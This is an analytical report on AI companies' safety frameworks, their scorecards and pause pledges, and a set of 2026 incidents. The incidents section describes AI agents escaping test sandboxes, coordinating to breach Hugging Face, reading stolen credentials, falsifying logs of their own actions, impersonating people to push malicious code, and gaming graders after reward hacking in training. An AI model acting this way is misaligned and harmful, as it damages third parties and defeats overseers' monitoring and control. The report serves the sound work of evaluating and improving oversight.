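The companies scored lowest on looking for dangers that nobody has described yet. Eight of the twelve scored zero and none scored above 10%. OpenAI had done better in its first framework, where it promised a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Every company scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance. xAI went further than most by defining the harm it wanted to prevent as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it set no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind set no limit on the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

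Numbers were scarce elsewhere too, though OpenAI had one of the few measurable thresholds. It would treat AI self-improvement as critical if, for several months, progress comparable to the leap from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company gave a similar figure for its safeguards, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks. Outsiders could therefore sometimes tell when a model was dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not how effective those safeguards had to be.

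For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues looked for assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a capable model won't cause harm. The median score was 6%. Anthropic committed to developing an "affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches. OpenAI listed properties that would make a misaligned model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but didn't specify how it would measure them.

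Independent oversight was also rare. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic had a clearly designated executive for AI risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer also approves training and deployment decisions, so the person who should challenge a decision may be the one who made it. OpenAI and Naver each had a board-level committee with real power over risk decisions, and both scored 90% on that criterion. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all scored zero on that criterion.

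### The 51% company

The bottom row of the table, called the peer ceiling, is the study's best evidence that companies could do more. It combines the highest score any company earned on each criterion, using the usual weights.

Some of the best provisions came from companies that few people would name as leaders in AI safety. Naver committed to repeating its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's performance rose sixfold. G42 was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers, and it promised an annual external audit of its compliance. NVIDIA planned regular safety drills. Amazon wrote nearly three pages on the security of its models, including the encryption standards it uses. Companies outside the leading five had the best provision on 24 of the 65 criteria.

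The ceiling is highest in risk governance, at 75% against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is mostly a problem of adoption, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 28%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out what a good provision would look like. Among safeguards, the best score was 74% for securing a model against theft, where teams could borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but 40% for preventing misuse, where designers had no equivalent source.

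However, the 51% figure reflects only what companies have been willing to write. A company that doesn't train the most dangerous models can easily make an ambitious promise because it may never have to keep it, a possibility the study raises. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and supplied several of the top marks. Even so, on each of the other 41 criteria, at least one of the five leading developers had the best provision or tied for it, so those companies could improve a good deal just by copying one another.

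### Which versions SaferAI scored

The scores describe documents that are now at least partly out of date. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and doesn't carry over to the current one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Version 2.2 paired capability levels with the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't meet them.

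It also does not apply to the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

The study scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and the August 2025 version of xAI's. Both companies had replaced their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks as a result. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had previously given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained these changes, whereas Anthropic published detailed reasons for version 3.0 of its own framework,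 which readers could then dispute.

OpenAI has also since added a second framework, and Meta's framework, which had left out loss of control, included provisions on it by June 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the table above is best read as a record of the industry around the end of 2025.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The risk assessment domain concerns the tests that companies have actually carried out on their current flagship models.

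The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded companies against fixed descriptions of good practice, not against each other. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

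The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Each cell in the table below shows the winter 2025 result first, then the summer 2026 result. The numbers are on the American grade-point scale, where C is 2.0 and A+ is 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) → C+ (2.66) | C+ → B- | B → C+ |
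| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) → C (2.28) | C+ → C+ | B → C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) → C (2.01) | C+ → C | C+ → C+ |
| Meta | D (1.10) → D+ (1.32) | D+ → C- | D → D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) → D- (0.88) | D- → D- | D+ → F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) → D- (0.87) | F → D- | D → F |
| xAI | D (1.17) → F (0.65) | D+ → D | D → D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) → F (0.47) | F → F | D → F |
| Mistral | not graded → F (0.33) | not graded → F | not graded → F |

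OpenAI's overall grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3, though the report's text still calls it a C+. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek were about half a point each and are harder to dismiss. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of a small change in score came from the companies and how much from the reviewers.

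Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework, yet each got a D- for its framework grade, one step below xAI, which had published one. Reviewers gave the two companies some credit for their safety teams and for signing voluntary commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. Anthropic's framework grade rose to a B- even though the company had withdrawn its unilateral pause pledge. One reviewer thought the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", while others valued the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review.

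Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company.

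Anthropic's grades for what it wrote and what it tested therefore moved in opposite directions. This is weak evidence of any trend, because the movements are small and the panels differed. It is still a good reason to keep the two grades separate, since averaging them would hide the difference.

### Do the two scorecards confirm each other?

Both organisations rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's framework indicators and the evidence SaferAI had collected. The institute's own reviewers did the grading, but if SaferAI had overlooked an important passage or asked the wrong question, they could easily have repeated the mistake.

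The overlap dates back to at least July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet from that month, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), contains criteria that reappear in the SaferAI study with almost the same wording and weights. In both, half the mark for handling known risks depends on covering those in the scientific literature, and the other half on justifying any omissions. xAI scored 5% for risk identification on the sheet, and Stelling and colleagues later gave it 22%. xAI had published a new framework in between, so scores based on these criteria do reflect at least some changes in the documents.

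The disagreements are more revealing of what each organisation values. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind's framework one step ahead of Meta's. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that covers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own narrow focus on written commitments. Meta described specific ways that a catastrophe could unfold and how it would monitor released models, while Google DeepMind more often reserved the right to decide later. Giving credit for research or detailed model reports would favour Google DeepMind.

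The institute's campaigning is a separate concern, because a company could test its models well and still do badly on three of the indicators. One is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The others are its stance on AI safety legislation and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI, which had answered in the winter, did not.

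All three indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, moving one from the lowest grade to the highest would change a company's overall score by about 0.07. That could move OpenAI back to a C+, but it couldn't raise a D to a B. None of the three is among the four indicators for safety frameworks. The choice of reviewers may affect the grades more. The institute picked them for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several publicly advocate regulation or caution. A panel with different views might weigh the same evidence differently.

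### What the marks leave out

SaferAI's fixed weights avoid this dependence on each reviewer's priorities, but they have some peculiar effects. A commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short counts for about 3% of the total. Anthropic scored 50% on that criterion, so it could have deleted its pause commitment and lost less than two points. Adding a complete numerical risk tolerance, chosen through a proper public process, would have raised its score by about eight points, to 42%. Most people would probably consider the loss of the pause commitment more serious than such a small drop suggests, and a reader who looked only at the total would hardly notice it.

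The study also cannot show whether a company follows its framework, or whether its staff take precautions that the framework leaves out. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report it had committed to. They argue that companies ought to publish the practices the study scored, so a low mark at least means that the framework, as written, describes inadequate risk management. A high mark is harder to interpret, because a company can earn credit for a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything wrong.

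The Future of Life Institute assesses more than frameworks, but it still depends mainly on what companies disclose and must assume their official reports are truthful. It can't assess how well a developer protects its model weights, because companies rarely publish this. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. The bank from the earlier example could use the scores to compare how potential suppliers govern themselves, but it would still have to test whether the agent leaks customers' records.

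### Are low scores a fair criticism?

Frontier AI is young, and it would be odd if developers had matched aviation or nuclear power within about two years of writing their first policies. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this defence of the companies, describing their standard as aspirational and the low scores as possibly natural for a field at this stage. But they point out that a company could nearly triple the median score using only provisions its peers have already written.

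A stronger defence is that precise promises can do harm. A company that fixes a threshold before anyone understands the danger may later spend its effort meeting a rule that no longer makes sense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. SaferAI acknowledges that public scoring could add to the problem by encouraging companies to write impressive commitments for the sake of their reputations. California's fines for broken promises discourage companies from making such commitments.

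Stelling and colleagues reply that the answer depends on what the frameworks are for. Loose wording and frequent revision may be sensible if a framework is mainly a tool for a company's own learning, but outsiders who are supposed to hold the company to it need to be able to tell when it has broken a promise. They think the current documents are better suited to learning, while lawmakers increasingly rely on them for accountability. They don't say which purpose should take priority, but they suggest that companies publish a log of every change with the reasons for it. A company could then correct a bad threshold, and outsiders could see whether it had learned something or just lowered its standards.

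The field's youth is a good defence for weak risk analysis, where even the best provisions score poorly and the methods may not exist yet. It is a much weaker defence for governance, because a company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to set up an internal audit team or to promise not to interfere with its outside evaluators' reports.

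## What did the incidents of 2026 show about safety in practice?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests that should have affected nobody outside them. Incidents like these give evidence about whether a company's precautions hold up against a capable model, which a framework's score can't show. They show that a failure is possible and often how it happened, but not how common such failures are, partly because unnoticed failures can't be counted.

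### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret code. According to its technical report, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but the agent could install software through an internal service that could reach the internet.

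Many agents got stuck on their tasks and began leaving one another messages in that service. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They found users' login credentials exposed online, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

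OpenAI had received warnings for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in the software service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

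A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage hadn't known about the message board or understood its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

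Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, eight days after the breach began. By then, the agents had already turned back to OpenAI's network. Responders started stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

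In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the breach. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had taken, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI went public the next day. The company was slow to notice the breach, but it disclosed it quickly once it understood what had happened.

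### Why the agents did it

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. An agent with an unsolvable task and a large computing budget kept looking for another way to pass.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of this behaviour to training. In one earlier exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, so OpenAI had rewarded some of the behaviour that its sandbox later had to contain.

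OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the agents generalised from this to using unofficial channels. They divided up the work on the message board and took instructions from one another. In one case, an agent's written reasoning shows it hesitating over an unauthorised action on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it did.

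Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in quickly, even though the agents recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task. A few refused to take part. A developer that relied on its models to restrain themselves would have had very little protection here.

### What the outside reviewers added

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

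When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role in the attack, it thought the agents had been trying to get the test solutions. After their review, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret codes, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

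The reviewers also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record of its own actions show a different command or result from the real one. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report, however, states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records. Which records were changed matters because a monitor that reads a falsified log could miss an attack.

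OpenAI set limits on the review. It could redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the work, though the reviewers reported that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. They agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's response. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out deception.

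The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and of some of their reasons, but it provides no independent evidence that OpenAI's repairs work. Cotra went further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the world's last.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, supplied the test environment, and Anthropic supplied the instructions.

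Claude was told in those instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, so no agent had to break out of it to get online.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In its written reasoning, it eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, but it carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, one of which belonged to a security company. It had considered in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded from mistaken clues that the internet it saw was a simulation. In the remaining run, an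 unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic suggests newer models may respond better, but cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The runs used different scenarios, so the models didn't face the same choice.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). This view persuasively explains how the attacks began, since each model had been told to attack a target and given false information about where it was. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued.

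The same vendor's environment also let models from OpenAI and Meta reach real organisations. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular notified it on 29 July of a test in which an OpenAI model had exploited a real website, again because the fictional target had the same name. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave a Meta model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. An Irregular spokesperson told ComplexDiscovery that the Meta case came from the fault Anthropic had already disclosed.

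Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the later disclosures to the same underlying issue, arising from a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, so Irregular's explanation fits the attacks on the company with the matching name better than it fits the other two incidents. Either way, one vendor's mistake affected several developers, so counting each developer's announcement as an independent failure would overstate the number of separate failures.

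Irregular says it missed the attacks partly because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says the logs of a hacking test are so full of suspicious behaviour that ordinary security software flags almost everything, which makes it hard to tell a forbidden attack from a permitted one. But an operator can notice that a supposedly offline machine is connected to the internet without making that distinction. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests began could have helped.

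Woodward, an outside critic quoted by The Record, objected that Irregular's account included no dates, no names of those responsible for the corrections and no way to verify them. A developer that hires an outside tester may gain an independent view of its model, but it also has to trust the tester's security.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, across seven models, in simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

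Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, most of them part of one sustained line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

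The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An agent had also posted messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the challenge. Separate runs could therefore affect one another through the internet, even with only one agent per test.

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Irregular's figure of less than one in 10,000 comes from different tests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. In AISI's test, the agents had a hard task and open internet access, and AISI had not told them how they could use the internet. An error in some of the prompts also led agents to think they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions,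 so the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. It conceded that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. ComplexDiscovery mentions a similar incident with the Kimi model, which a company called Frontier Security was testing with AISI's benchmark software.

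### How long the cases took to surface

| Case | Activity began | Developer or tester noticed | Public disclosure | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, and a firm rule for stopping a test |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April at the latest for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | A check that the test environment was offline |
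| AISI's hacking challenge | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | Limits on internet use, and live monitoring |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic contacted them on 27 July, at least 88 days after the earliest incident. In the Australian Medicare portal case, the access took place on 18 June and the government was informed on 10 September, 84 days later. A delay like this can mean that a company noticed late, reported late, or both. Anthropic notified people three days after it found the incidents, so most of the delay came from noticing late. The two Medicare dates alone aren't enough to tell which happened in that case.

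Disclosure also helped other companies find their own failures. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI discover that its agents were involved. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which exposed the fault at Irregular that had affected other developers. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, several of these cases might have stayed hidden for longer. This is a practical argument for prompt public reporting, apart from what a company owes its victims.

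### Failures that a release rule would miss

All the cases in the table happened during testing, and the Hugging Face breach originated in training, yet frameworks focus on the decision to release a model. A rule against releasing a dangerous model wouldn't have stopped the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The damage was also far below what OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm.

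Several of the failures were ordinary. Irregular and Anthropic didn't check a network connection. OpenAI gave many of its agents the same credentials for the software service, and its staff lacked a clear rule for stopping a test. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests. That is not quite true of OpenAI, which received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. For monitoring to work, someone must also have the authority and instructions to act on an alert.

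Other parts were new. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in software and pooled their discoveries, so a weakness that one agent couldn't exploit became useful to hundreds. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Locking down the software service would have closed one route, but the agents would still have had a reason to look for another.

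After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures are weaker evidence of a pattern than their number suggests, because so many came from Irregular's environment. But OpenAI's sandbox, Irregular's environment and AISI's simulated networks failed separately, and each belonged to an organisation with considerable expertise, so at least some less experienced testers are probably doing no better.

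### Safeguards lowered on purpose

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stress that the models weren't running with the protections that customers get. They had good reason to remove some of these protections, because testing with the filters on measures the filters as well as the model, and may underestimate what an attacker could do after getting past them.

The protections might also have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that using the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. If the companies' own assessments are right, the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent like the bank's would attack a third party. But ChatGPT's safeguards didn't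 protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't testing the product that had them.

The argument justifies the missing filters better than the missing monitors, because blocking an agent changes the test result and alerting staff doesn't. OpenAI was already using monitors on many training runs to read models' written reasoning, but it didn't use them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The earlier monitors might have performed less well, because OpenAI has since studied the incident closely and expanded its monitoring.

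With the filters off, the safety of people outside the company depended on the sandbox and the staff watching it. Anthropic accepts this, writing that such tests are safe only if the environment properly contains the model.

### New rules for testing

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in its more capable Astra class, the rule also covers all other tool use. High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI also paused some training while it made changes.

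The most concrete change is a new rule for the most severe alerts: staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that nothing was wrong, provided that OpenAI classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

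AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and live monitors that can block an agent's actions. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor future tests continuously and check vendors more strictly. Irregular plans to agree more clearly with its customers on each test's set-up and to check before every run that fictional names don't match real ones. OpenAI said it would review how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access, the conditions for stopping and how quickly a tester must report an incident.

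These measures deal well with the ordinary faults. A tester can verify that a machine is offline, and an auditor could check whether staff had paused a test within 30 minutes. It is much harder to verify that a model has stopped looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for admitting that a task is impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. The August review of the Hugging Face breach covered neither question.

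## Have developers kept their commitments as capabilities grew?

Safety frameworks consist largely of promises about future models, and in 2026 several developers had to apply those promises to existing ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, before its models had reached the levels that called for the most demanding safeguards. Over the summer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the top threshold for cyberattacks in the company's framework. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days after first warning that it might have reached that threshold.

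### Faster models, slower rules

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Epoch scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored that model at 167. Epoch estimates that scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year.

METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, though it later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to a fifth. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer give a trustworthy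 figure for the most capable models.

The task-length horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, going by METR's January figures. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(6/4)) between half-yearly reviews and 8 (2^(12/4)) between yearly ones. At METR's faster rate, the factors would be about 4 and 17.

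Companies schedule these reviews differently. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. OpenAI tests each new model that might cross a threshold, and reviews its list of dangers "periodically" or when it learns something important, with no fixed schedule. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

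OpenAI has revised its main framework more slowly than that. It published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, and by August 2026 it was working on another. Each gap was about sixteen months, long enough for task length to grow sixteenfold if it doubles every four months. Anthropic has sped up its revisions, issuing five of its policy's nine versions between February and July 2026.

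A time horizon measures success on a set of tasks, most of them in software, so an eightfold increase in a year doesn't mean that risk grew eightfold. A model might improve a great deal and still not help someone make a weapon, then become useful for it after one more small gain. The risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. The shape of the trend depends on the measure, since Epoch's index has risen by a fairly steady number of points while METR's horizon has multiplied. Companies can also act between reviews. Anthropic, for instance, has to publish an extra assessment whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report.

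In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity under its own framework, and on 1 September it placed Astra at the next and highest level, Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A company that reviewed its rules once a year could have gone from the first date to the second without a review.

### How the pause pledges changed

Anthropic wrote that its first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic called the policy its "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its most ambitious safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry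 and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The earlier promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, who compared the versions for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

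OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but the company loosened this limit in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Under the second version, OpenAI can release a High-capability model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

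The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when announcing Astra's release.

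Google DeepMind's original *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) stated that the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protective steps, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Under later versions, the company's response may involve a pause. Of the four companies, Meta made the plainest promise to stop development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in the summer of 2026 that all four had weakened or dropped their pause commitments, which the panel called "moving the goalposts".

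The changes behind that verdict differ considerably in size. Anthropic dropped a general promise to stop. OpenAI kept a rule to halt development at its highest threshold but made it easier to release models below that level.

### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic kept its promise at the first serious threshold. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to models that might help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic reports that it could do this alone and at a reasonable cost, and that its staff developed better filters because of the policy.

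The problem was with the higher levels, which Anthropic had left mostly undefined in 2023, expecting to fill them in as models improved. By 2026 it thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections it had outlined. It cited the research organisation RAND's finding that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic writes that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

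Anthropic's tests were also less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but uncertain results gave it only a weak case.

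Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund describe another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause.

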